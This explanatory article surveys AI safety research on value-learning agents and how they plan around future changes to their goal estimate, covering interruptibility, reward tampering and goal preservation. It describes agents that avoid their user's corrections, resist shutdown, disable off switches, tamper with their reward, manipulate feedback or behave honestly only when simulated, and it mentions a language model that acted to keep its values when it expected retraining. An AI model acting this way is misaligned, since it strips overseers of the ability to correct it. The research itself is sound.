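# How value-learning agents should plan for changes in their own estimate of the goal

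## What does it mean for an agent to foresee changes in its own estimate of the goal?

A value learner is an artificial agent that estimates what people want from evidence and acts on that estimate while the evidence is still coming in. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about the goal, such as a person's choices, corrections or ratings, and leave the agent to infer the goal itself. Dewey (2011) defined the term in *Learning What to Value*. He was worried about ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Collecting reward is not a human goal, so a very capable agent of that kind would often work against the people around it.

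An agent's estimate of its goal changes as evidence arrives, and a capable agent can foresee this. If it can predict traffic, it can also predict that by this evening it will have heard from its user, changed its view of the goal, and begun acting differently as a result. Whether it should plan on that basis is less obvious than it seems.

People mostly handle it well when their idea of what someone else needs changes. *Superintelligence 21*, an online discussion of value learning, compares the agent to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs, and so follows a best guess while trying to find out more. If the helper is shopping for her and she mentions that she can't eat dairy, the helper puts the cheese back. The helper wouldn't avoid her calls to protect the shopping list. But some quite natural ways of building a value learner produce an agent that would avoid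 information to keep its estimate of the goal from changing.

### Learning on the job

Not every system that learns a goal faces this question. Often an expert demonstrates a task, and the system infers the expert's goal and stops learning before it acts. In an essay on Arbital about inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives interaction as the reason to combine learning and acting. We would like a machine to ask when it is unsure and to tell its user what it has and hasn't understood, and it can use the replies only if it is still learning while it acts. One might add that users often notice a mistake only when they see the machine begin to make it.

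In some formal models, the agent learns the goal while acting on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both earn reward according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at first. Such models are now called assistance games. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, by a researcher who joined the same Berkeley group as an intern in 2017, stresses that the aim was always helpful behaviour, which includes giving the human openings to inform the robot, rather than learning the correct reward first and then working out the best behaviour.

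### The objective, the estimate and the rule that connects them

A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each whole history. Much of the older literature uses "utility function" for the same thing. A policy is a rule that picks an action given what the agent has seen so far. Unlike a fixed list of moves, a policy can contain a clause such as "if the user objects, turn round".

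The true objective is the reward function that the human wants the agent to serve. The agent cannot observe it directly, so it relies on a current estimate, which is either its best guess or a probability distribution over the candidates. An update rule turns feedback into a new estimate. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives each of these its own symbol. In a slightly simplified version of its notation, R(s; θ) is the score that a reward function with parameter θ assigns to state s. The true objective is θ\*, and the function in force at time t is θₜ. The update rule is a probability distribution over θₜ₊₁ that depends on θₜ, θ\*, the state of the world and the agent's own action. Because it depends on the action, what the agent does today can affect which goal it pursues tomorrow, if only by determining whether it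 meets the person who would correct it.

If the update rule is sound, the next correction repairs a wrong estimate. A bad update rule is worse. A participant in the comment thread *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* describes someone at gunpoint who reports, on demand, being maximally happy. An agent whose rule assumes people are perfectly rational will conclude that this person likes being threatened. Its estimate has moved in the wrong direction, although the true objective has not changed.

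Treating the true objective as fixed is an assumption. Another participant in the thread describes the usual Bayesian set-up as treating human preferences as a hidden cause of what the agent observes, fixed before its first action. Everitt and colleagues likewise consider only a single intended task that does not change. Real people are messier, and the Berkeley retrospective calls it "very weird" that the human in the original assistance game knows their own reward function. The fixed case is still the right place to begin, because if foresight causes trouble even when the right answer is stable, letting that answer change is unlikely to help.

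### The delivery robot

In an example from Christiano's essay, a robot has to bring an item from a shop but is unsure whether the user wants it at home or at the office. On the evidence so far, it assigns a probability of 60% to home and 40% to the office. It gets a reward of 1 for delivering to the right place and 0 for the wrong place, and nothing else about the trip matters. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot heading for the wrong place, the user will say so, and the robot can draw the right conclusion.

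Christiano mentions a detour around the restaurant that carries a penalty, but doesn't say how large the penalty is. Suppose it is 0.05. Suppose too that the user always notices the robot on the direct route and always answers truthfully, so silence confirms the home address. Assume also that changing course at the restaurant carries no penalty and that the robot knows all this. On the detour, the robot learns nothing before it delivers. It must therefore choose between the routes before it knows what the user would say on the direct one.

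The robot can act on its current estimate by turning a 60/40 split into a reward function in either of two ways, and Christiano allows for both. It can adopt the single best guess, which scores a home delivery at 1 and an office delivery at 0. Or it can weight the candidates by their probabilities, so that home scores 0.6 and the office 0.4.

Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise such a split. The robot multiplies the probability of each candidate by how likely the new evidence would be if that candidate were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose it learns, before setting out, that the user has a meeting at the office this afternoon, and that this is twice as likely if the item belongs at the office as if it belongs at home. Home keeps its weight of 0.6 and the office goes from 0.4 to 0.8. After rescaling, home has a probability of about 43% and the office about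 57%, so one fairly weak piece of evidence has changed the robot's best guess.

The pair of probabilities is the robot's belief state. A robot that plans with belief states treats its beliefs as part of its situation, alongside its position on the map. Standing outside the restaurant at 60/40 is then a different situation from standing in the same spot certain that the goal is the office, and the robot can work out how each route leads from one to the other.

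An agent foresees an update when it knows how its estimate might change and what it would do in each case, even though it doesn't know which change will happen. On the direct route, the robot expects its belief in "home" to jump to 100% with probability 0.6 and to drop to 0% with probability 0.4. The average of those outcomes is 60%, the same as its current belief. This is true of Bayesian updating in general. An agent can be sure that its estimate will move, but it can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because then it should have adjusted the estimate already.

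The value of information is the gain in expected reward from learning something before choosing. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes. Picking blindly earns 0.5 on average and picking after looking earns 1, so looking is worth 0.5. This calculation is simple because the prize is worth the same before and after looking. A value learner, however, revises how it scores outcomes as it learns, so someone has to decide which scoring to use to measure the gain.

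### Three ways to plan

The designs that Everitt and colleagues distinguish amount to three answers to this question. Two of them have TI in their names, for time-inconsistency, meaning that an agent's later choices undo the work of its earlier ones. In their example, an agent on a grid spends several moves pushing rocks into a goal area, then pulls them out after its reward function changes, to make room for diamonds.

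- A **TI-ignoring agent** scores plans by its current estimate and assumes that its later actions will serve that estimate too.
- A **TI-considering agent** scores plans by its current estimate but predicts that its later actions will serve the updated one.
- A **direct learning agent** optimises the true objective, fixed but unknown to it, and treats every update as evidence about that objective.

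These agents differ in which reward function they use to score future states and in which states they expect. A standard reinforcement learner adds up R(Sₜ; θₜ) over future times t, scoring each state with the reward function it will have at that time, so it gains by arranging to have a generous one. TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents instead add up R(Sₜ; θₖ), where k is the present moment, so they gain nothing from having a more generous function later. They differ only in the states Sₜ they expect. The TI-ignoring agent predicts the states that would follow if all its later actions served θₖ, while the TI-considering agent predicts those that will follow when its later actions serve θₖ₊₁, θₖ₊₂ and so on. A direct learning agent adds up R(Sₜ; θ\*) and, since it doesn't know θ\*, averages over its beliefs about it.

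Only the TI-ignoring agent, then, lacks foresight. The TI-considering and direct learning agents can make the same predictions about the world. In the delivery example, each gives a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, and each predicts that it would go. They disagree about whether that would be a bad outcome, because the TI-considering agent scores the office trip by its current estimate, which favours home, while the direct learning agent counts it as a delivery to the right address.

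### How the question arose

The problem is older than value learning. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003, revised until 2006) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Such a machine might run experiments to learn about its environment, since running an experiment can have higher expected utility than not running it. It can also change its own utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Hibbard took this to mean that such agents would not choose any change to their utility function that was incompatible with the one they had.

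Under Schmidhuber's scheme, a machine can accept new facts freely, but a new goal has to score well under the existing goal. This division is sensible for a machine that already has the right goal. It is harder to apply to a value learner, because "no, take it to the office" can count as either a new fact or a new goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro turns the point about goals into a general prediction that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation, he imagines a malicious arsonist converting a book-loving agent into one that burns books. Judged by its original goal, the converted agent is worse than useless. The argument depends on the agent thinking ahead about what its altered self would do, so Everitt and colleagues treat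 Omohundro's agents as TI-considering. But those agents start out with a goal that is worth protecting and was never meant to be provisional.

Dewey's value learners had a provisional goal. According to the entry *Value Learning* on the forum LessWrong, his agent considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its Bayesian probability. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) asked when an agent that learns its values during development, roughly as children do, would have reason to steer which values it ends up with. He believed that nobody had formally addressed the issue before. The assistance-game paper followed in 2016, and Stuart Russell, a co-author, later brought the same outlook to a wider public in his book *Human Compatible*. According to the passage quoted in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, "Human Compatible"*, he proposes machines whose only objective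 is to realise human preferences and which are at first uncertain what those preferences are.

Christiano's essay probably dates from 2016 or a little earlier, since a comment on Armstrong's September 2016 post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, appears to point readers to it. Christiano also had not seen the issue considered explicitly. He did not think it was a serious obstacle to value learning, and he sketched two fixes, one of which builds on Dewey. But he suspected that unspoken disagreements about details like this lay behind many arguments over superintelligence.

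Everitt and colleagues compared these designs. They suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem, trace the TI-ignoring approach to work by Orseau and Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt, and class the assistance game as direct learning. They acknowledge that most of the designs were not new by 2021. Their contribution was to state the assumptions under which each design does or does not give an agent a reason to interfere with its own reward function. They also used some new names. In earlier papers, the TI-considering agent appears as "realistic" or "corruption aware", and the TI-ignoring agent as "corruption unaware".

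## What happens when an agent plans as though its current estimate were final?

Like any other value learner, a TI-ignoring agent revises its estimate when feedback arrives and acts on the new one. It differs only in that its plans don't account for future revisions.

Suppose the present moment is k and the reward function in force is θₖ. For each policy π, the agent predicts the states that would follow if it carried out π to the last step, m, and adds up their scores:

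V(π) = E[ R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₖ) ]

The agent picks the policy with the highest V and performs its first action. At the next step it plans again with θₖ₊₁, which may be a different function. It therefore plans each time as though it will control all its later actions and its reward function will never change. The agent needs a model of how the world responds to its actions, but not of how its goal will change. That makes it simpler to program than a TI-considering agent, which has to work backwards from the last step through what each later version of itself would do.

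A programmer can easily build this agent by accident. Everitt and colleagues warn that someone programming a direct learning agent will be tempted to infer a best guess at the goal from the data so far and score simulated futures with it, which produces a TI-ignoring agent instead. A direct learning agent has to work out, for every simulated future, what it would have learned along the way.

### Correction by luck

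In the delivery example, the robot is 60% confident that the item belongs at home. It scores the direct route at 0.6 and the detour around the restaurant at 0.55, because it subtracts 0.05 for the detour and, planning this way, can't detect any benefit from it. The robot takes the direct route and passes the user. If the item belongs at the office, the user says so and the robot turns round. It always delivers to the right place, but only because the restaurant happens to be on the direct route.

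Now suppose the user is having lunch in a park off the route, and a visit carries a reward penalty of 0.05. Going straight home scores 0.6, while going to the park and then home scores 0.55. The robot therefore goes straight home, and its expected true reward is 0.6. If it had asked the user and followed the answer, its expected true reward would have been 0.95. Asking would be worthwhile with any penalty below 0.4, but a TI-ignoring robot won't accept any penalty to ask.

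Weighting the two addresses by their probabilities doesn't help, even though the robot then takes the office into account. Take the policy "visit the park and do what the user says". There is a 60% chance that this leads to a home delivery, which the robot currently scores at 0.6, and a 40% chance that it leads to an office delivery, which it scores at 0.4. The average is 0.52, or 0.47 after subtracting the 0.05 penalty for the visit. The best of the three policies comes last because the robot still scores an office delivery at 0.4 even when the user has just asked for one. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano makes the general complaint that an agent that overlooks future changes in its values won't actively seek information, as we wanted it to do.

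### Going back and forth

Christiano also remarks that such an agent could go round in circles forever. He doesn't give an example, but one is easy to construct. Suppose the robot starts midway between home and the office, ten minutes from each, and its estimate flips every eight minutes. It sets off for home. After eight minutes it is two minutes from the door, but the estimate flips and it turns round. Eight minutes later it is back at the midpoint, where the estimate flips again and it heads for home. It never reaches either place. Each time it turns, it expects to arrive, because it plans as though its estimate won't change again.

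This could not happen forever to a robot that updates by Bayes' rule on a fixed question and has the right model of the evidence. The average of the robot's possible next probabilities for "home", weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals its present probability. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. By a standard theorem, a martingale that stays between fixed bounds settles down to a limit with probability 1. The theorem applies here because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

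To see why, imagine a ticket that pays 1 if the item belongs at home and is always priced at the robot's current probability that it does. A trader buys a ticket when the price is 0.4 or lower, sells it when the price reaches 0.6, and then repeats the process. Each complete upward swing earns the trader at least 0.2. If the price never reaches 0.6 after the last purchase, the trader loses at most 0.4 on that ticket. But the prices are fair, so the trader can't expect to profit. The expected number of upward swings over the robot's entire life is therefore at most 0.4 divided by 0.2, or two, however much evidence the robot sees.

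The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will settle before its deadline, and a couple of reversals can waste a whole afternoon. It also doesn't guarantee that the robot will settle on the right address. The robot's belief might also converge to exactly 50%, while its best guess keeps flipping because of tiny fluctuations. A robot that uses probability-weighted scores would then score the addresses almost equally, so even a small penalty for travel would stop it turning round.

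Endless swings between confident opinions require some other fault, such as a badly calibrated learner. Suppose the robot believes that the user sends either 60% or 40% of all parcels home, when the real figure is 50%. Each home delivery multiplies the odds on the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each office delivery divides them by 1.5. Since the two kinds of delivery are equally common, the logarithm of the odds takes a random walk. Although the robot calculates the odds correctly, it will become almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and so on without end.

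The other possibility is that someone keeps editing the goal, so the estimate has nothing fixed to converge on. This is common in practice. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six language models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew part of the request midway. The agents often kept acting on stale assumptions, or failed to reconcile what they had already done on the site with the new request. The circling robot fails differently, because it adopts each new goal immediately and completely. But these results show that switching goals midway is hard even for an agent that doesn't resist it.

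### Rocks and diamonds

The TI-ignoring agent looks like a mistake so far, but the argument for it is that an agent that never considers its updates has no reason to interfere with them.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with their gridworld of rocks and diamonds. At each step, the reward is

θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds, so the intended rewards are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks instead. If it steps on the user's tile, the user sets both rewards to their intended values. Two other tiles represent the two rewards, and stepping on either one switches that reward between −1 and +1. The agent can therefore accept a correction, walk around the user to avoid it, or rewrite its own reward function.

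A standard reinforcement learner sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything, because it gains from a more generous function. The TI-ignoring agent plans to collect rocks and sets off towards them. Its plans use the current numbers throughout, so it has no reason to visit the number tiles or avoid the user. It walks across the user's tile, receives the correction and then gathers diamonds.

The example reflects a general result that Everitt and colleagues label Claim 3. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if that function is private and state-based. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it can cause it and doing so would raise the reward it is optimising. Proving Claim 3 therefore means showing that, in the agent's model, its action cannot affect the scores it is adding up through a later reward function. There are three ways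 such an effect could occur.

- **Through later actions.** A new reward function would change what the agent does next, and so which states follow. The TI-ignoring agent leaves this out of its plans by design.
- **Through the world.** The reward function might affect the state directly, for instance if other agents could read it and would cooperate only with agents that had a friendly one. Privacy rules this out.
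- **Through the scoring.** The current function might give points for having a particular function later. A state-based function can't do this, because it looks only at the state.

With all three closed, the agent gains nothing by changing its reward function or by protecting it. Even a weaker result for a TI-considering agent requires the further assumption that later reward functions carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might provoke the user into a correction just to learn from the reaction. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption because it plans as though it will never see the later functions.

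Everitt and colleagues regard Claim 3 as somewhat stronger than their result for direct learning agents. Direct learning agents want information about the goal, and one that wants it badly enough might forcibly interrogate its user. The TI-ignoring agent will never do that because it is indifferent to such information, though the same indifference makes it miss the trip to the park.

The gridworld makes the design look better than it is, though. In the version that Everitt and colleagues draw, the user stands next to the agent, on its way to the rocks. If the user were in a far corner, the same agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. If a number tile lay on its path, the agent would walk over it, corrupt its own reward function and then pursue the corrupted version. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a similar finding from a 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan, Daswani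 and Hutter: an "ignorant" agent, which plans without regard to changes in itself, risks modifying itself out of indifference. Everitt and colleagues accept the trade-off. They think the choice between ignoring and considering such changes depends on whether it matters more that the user can change the reward function or that the agent protects it from accidents.

### Interruptions that leave no trace

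The TI-ignoring design grew out of work on interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for carrying falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. The reward function was right, but the robot treated the interruptions as part of its task.

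Their remedy was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. To define when interruptions leave a learner unaffected, they compared the reward it would collect from each moment if the interruptions stopped for good with the reward the best possible agent would collect from the same point without interruptions. The learner is safely interruptible if the gap shrinks to zero, or in a weaker version if the average gap does, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever behaviour they impose. Early in training, however, an attempted interruption may only sometimes take effect, because an agent that people always stopped in the same place might never explore what lies beyond it. The probability that the agent obeys rises towards 1 over time.

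An agent that maximises its reward with the interruptions included can fail this test. In a small example from the paper, each step of delay halves the value of a reward. One course of action earns 1 per step, for a total of 2, but leads through a state where interruptions happen. If they happen at least half the time, that course is worth less than 1.75. Staying put earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8, so the maximiser stays put and never learns to do otherwise. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent resists shutdown whenever carrying on has higher value, including in the very general environments that Orseau and Armstrong consider. This is compatible with safe interruptibility, because a safely interruptible agent does not optimise for the world in which it actually gets interrupted.

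Some standard learning methods already have the property. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each estimating the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both methods nudge the entry towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. They differ in how they value that next state:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action available there.
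- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), the value of the action that the agent actually takes there.

If a person overrides the agent's next action, Sarsa includes the override in its learning target, so the agent learns to give low values to situations where people intervene. Q-learning's target leaves out the override because it is calculated as if the agent will take the best actions from then on. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They then fixed this problem in "Safe-Sarsa", which samples the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the one the person imposed.

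These proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weaker property for an agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in any computable deterministic environment. It keeps a fixed list of possible environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. It never returns to an environment that the evidence has contradicted and never moves past the true one, so it switches only finitely many times. This is a firmer guarantee against endless reversal than the delivery robot has, but it concerns beliefs about the environment rather than the goal.

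"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open the case of scheduled interruptions. If an agent will be interrupted for an hour every night at 2am, we want it to finish or secure its work beforehand. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again can't do this. The paper suggests that such cases might need a completely different solution.

### Blind to switches and whisky alike

Whether an algorithm behaves like Q-learning or like Sarsa when its actions are overridden depends on the equation it solves in the long run, and in particular on whether overridden actions appear in that equation. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed this by studying any situation in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. Earlier experiments had suggested that the difference was whether an algorithm learns "on-policy", meaning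 from the behaviour it is currently following, as Sarsa does and Q-learning doesn't. But Langlois and Everitt's "Virtual Sarsa", which uses the same repair as Safe-Sarsa, is on-policy and still ends up behaving like Q-learning.

They compared four algorithms, including empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies. Empirical Sarsa is the ordinary form of Sarsa, which learns from the actions that actually occur. Evolution strategies try out many policies and favour those that earn more reward, regardless of how they earn it. In one gridworld, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random.

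| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm handles both the supervisor and the whisky correctly, because one that ignores interference ignores it from either source. A designer can sometimes get around this by recording the whisky's effect as a feature of the environment and the supervisor's as an override, but the designer then has to know in advance which kinds of interference the agent should care about.

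A third test is the strongest case for ignoring. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and in either place it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Before allowing real work, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor repeatedly stopped them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task.

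Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms with the worst scores may be the best to have, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. That seems right, provided someone is watching and then repairs the reward.

Their results don't cover every method. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether algorithms that search directly over policies could easily be made safe. Langlois and Everitt found that one of these, REINFORCE, behaved differently from the other four methods on a small extra problem, but they left the explanation to future work. This is a sizeable gap because REINFORCE is an ancestor of the methods developers commonly use to train language models by reinforcement learning.

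### From overridden actions to changed goals

Later work has found problems that the 2016 definition doesn't measure. An agent may have no incentive to avoid interruptions and still recover badly from them. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied this in simulated drones that steer with a neural network that keeps a running memory of the flight. During an override, the network keeps updating that memory while something else chooses the path. When the drone regains control, the memory holds less usable information about the task, and the drone is more likely to collide. The paper tested three redesigns that give the network information about the interruption, and the best one cut these collisions by 74% compared with the standard network.

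An agent that ignores an intervention also loses the information it carries about the goal. Agents can instead be trained to avoid interventions, but *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how that can go wrong. If a supervisor steps in at every departure from the best behaviour, avoiding interventions leads to that behaviour. If the supervisor steps in only occasionally, many useless policies avoid interventions as well as good ones do. In the paper's example, the supervisor stops a lander that descends too fast near the ground, and the lander learns to stay away from the ground. The paper's method does better by combining the interventions with an earlier policy that already captures something about the task.

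Policymakers and engineers ask for more than indifference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanism. It recommends building the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. Such controls are meant to stop an agent from resisting interruption, whereas Orseau and Armstrong tried to remove its motive to resist.

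For a value learner, the most important distinction is between having an action overridden and having its goal changed. Q-learning ignores overrides of its actions, but it learns from whatever reward it receives, so a change to the reward function changes the values it learns. Everitt and colleagues had suggested, based on the results about overrides, that Q-learning might be naturally TI-ignoring. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a neural-network form of Q-learning on a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while the true objective still favours diamonds. The agent learned to exploit the switch. A true TI-ignoring agent would have evaluated the switch with its current reward function and found no benefit in using it.

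Opryshko and colleagues point out that earlier work on optimising the current reward function, including that of Everitt and colleagues, did not evaluate the idea in practice. Their agent starts with experience gathered in a version of the gridworld without the switch. When it receives a surprising reward, it simulates further training with and without the new experience, scores both resulting policies by its current estimate, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In their tests, it did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But it succeeds by predicting how an update would change its later behaviour and rejecting updates that would lower the score under its current estimate, which a TI-ignoring agent never does.

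## Why would an agent that foresees its updates try to prevent them?

A TI-considering agent predicts that feedback will change what it does, and it evaluates that change using its estimate of the goal from before the feedback. Everitt and colleagues represent this design as a series of separate agents, one for each time step, because the agent at each step has to plan for a successor that will act on a different estimate.

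The delivery robot can pass the user, who will send it to the right address, or take the detour, which carries a penalty of 0.05 and ends at home. Suppose it treats its best guess, home, as the goal, so that a home delivery scores 1 and an office delivery scores 0. If it passes the user, it has a 60% chance of being sent home and a 40% chance of being sent to the office, for an expected score of 0.6. The detour guarantees a home delivery and scores 0.95, so it takes the detour. Christiano's essay on Arbital draws the same conclusion about a robot that accurately models its own future behaviour. By the true objective, the detour scores only 0.55 on average, while passing the user scores 1.

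Suppose the robot weights the addresses by their probabilities and holds those weights fixed while it plans. Passing the user scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, the same as the trip to the park before its penalty is subtracted. The detour scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the robot still avoids the user.

Averaging weakens the motive. Suppose the probability of home, p, is above one half. To avoid the user, the best-guess robot will accept any penalty below 1 − p, and the averaging robot any penalty below (1 − p)(2p − 1). At 60%, these limits are 0.4 and 0.08. The averaging robot's limit peaks at 0.125 when p is 75% and falls to zero at 50%, where the robot scores both addresses equally and so loses nothing by being redirected. But the limit is never negative, so this robot never has a reason to seek the user out.

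Making the robot ignore feedback doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano points out that it would then keep heading for the house while the user protested. If the user might switch it off, it would again have a reason to take the detour.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

The detour is a small example of the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted in almost every capable system. A change to an agent's goal affects everything it does afterwards, so even a subtle change could be very harmful by the standard of its present goal. To achieve that goal, the agent should make sure that its later versions still pursue it. Omohundro didn't expect barriers to restrain a system that had a reason to get round them, because it would treat them as problems to solve. The argument assumes very little about what the goal is, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) includes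 goal preservation among the instrumental goals that theorists have proposed for agents with very different final goals.

Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will never replace its utility function if it judges each replacement by its current function and switches only when it expects a strict improvement. Without the requirement of strict improvement, the agent might switch whenever it expected the replacement to be no worse.

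Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, obtained a stronger result without that requirement. In their model, every action also selects the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Their "realistic" agent, later renamed TI-considering, values an action as

expected score of the next step + γ × expected score of what its next policy would go on to do,

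where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 and the initial utility function, u₁, supplies both scores. They proved that if the agent's first policy maximises this value, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to u₁, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopts a successor that would act badly, by the standard of u₁, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting this successor has a lower expected score than keeping the original policy. An agent that maximised its expected score would therefore not have adopted it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

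One example is a chess program that finds a command for replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that scores each future step with whatever function it will have by then would issue the command. A realistic agent, which scores future steps with its current function, would not issue it, because its altered self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games.

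That is the right outcome for chess, where winning is the goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues measure performance by u₁ throughout, and they warn about cases where u₁ isn't what the designers want. An agent with the wrong utility function will resist their attempts to correct it. A value learner whose utility function changes as it learns will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. An agent that needs to explore by sometimes trying actions that look poor may also have a reason to switch off its exploration.

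### What counts as preserving a reward function

The 2016 theorem covers changes that an agent makes to itself. In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues also allowed for changes by the user and asked what motives a TI-considering agent could have for influencing its reward function. Their Claim 2 states that the only instrumental goal the agent may have for influencing the function is to preserve it. Like Claim 3, this claim requires the function to be private and state-based. It also requires that later reward functions carry no information about how the world works.

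Under these assumptions, a new reward function can affect the score the agent computes now only by changing the agent's later actions. Those actions score highest under the current function if they are chosen to serve it, so the agent does best by keeping that function.

Everitt and colleagues use "preserve" fairly loosely. The agent accepts a change if every policy that is optimal under the new function was already optimal under the old one. Suppose the best-guess delivery robot gives any home delivery a score of 1, and the user is about to ask it to use the back door. A delivery to the back door is still a home delivery, so the robot has no reason to avoid hearing the request. But it does have a reason to avoid being told to deliver to the office instead, which is the correction the user most needs to be able to make.

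In his talk, Omohundro mentioned three odd cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function, and each seems to break one of these assumptions. In the first, the function refers to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero, so it isn't state-based. In the second, storing the function takes up so much memory that the agent would do better to delete the parts it doesn't expect to use. In the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict changes its function to value retaliation and reveals the change to deter others. The function isn't private in the last two cases, because its presence uses up resources or changes how others behave.

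### A dispute about timing

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take a necessary means to any goal the agent has, because the agent no longer has the old goal by the time that goal goes unmet.

A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* tests this on a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal before she finishes. If she doesn't press it, the wall never gets painted, but on the second day she doesn't mind. The critic says she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but rejects a step she needs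 to take to get one.

The critic must be right about a TI-considering agent. It scores the second day by the goal it has on the first, so it counts an unpainted wall as a failure whether or not it will care by then. But a co-author replies in the same discussion that the paper disputes only the claim that goal preservation follows from instrumental rationality alone, and accepts that a particular kind of agent might preserve its goals for other reasons. This is compatible with the theorems, which apply to agents that score the future with their current utility function. Whether an agent does so depends on how its designers build it or on what training produces. At least one language model has acted to keep its present values when it expected retraining, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

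### Cake or death

An agent could protect its values while still listening to people by asking leading questions, choosing whom to ask, or waiting to ask until that person is tired. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses the term "motivated value selection" for an agent's manipulation of the process that determines its later values.

His main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what it should value, and it can ask which is right before it acts. Each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce and 0 otherwise.

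If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it currently scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake, which it currently scores at 0.5, or causing three deaths. The average score is 1, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. The agent makes the same mistake as the averaging delivery robot, and he warns that designers can easily make it without noticing.

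The mistake comes from a small change to a formula. Armstrong's agent is supposed to choose the action a that maximises

Σ P(w | e, a) × Σ u(w) × P(u is correct | w),

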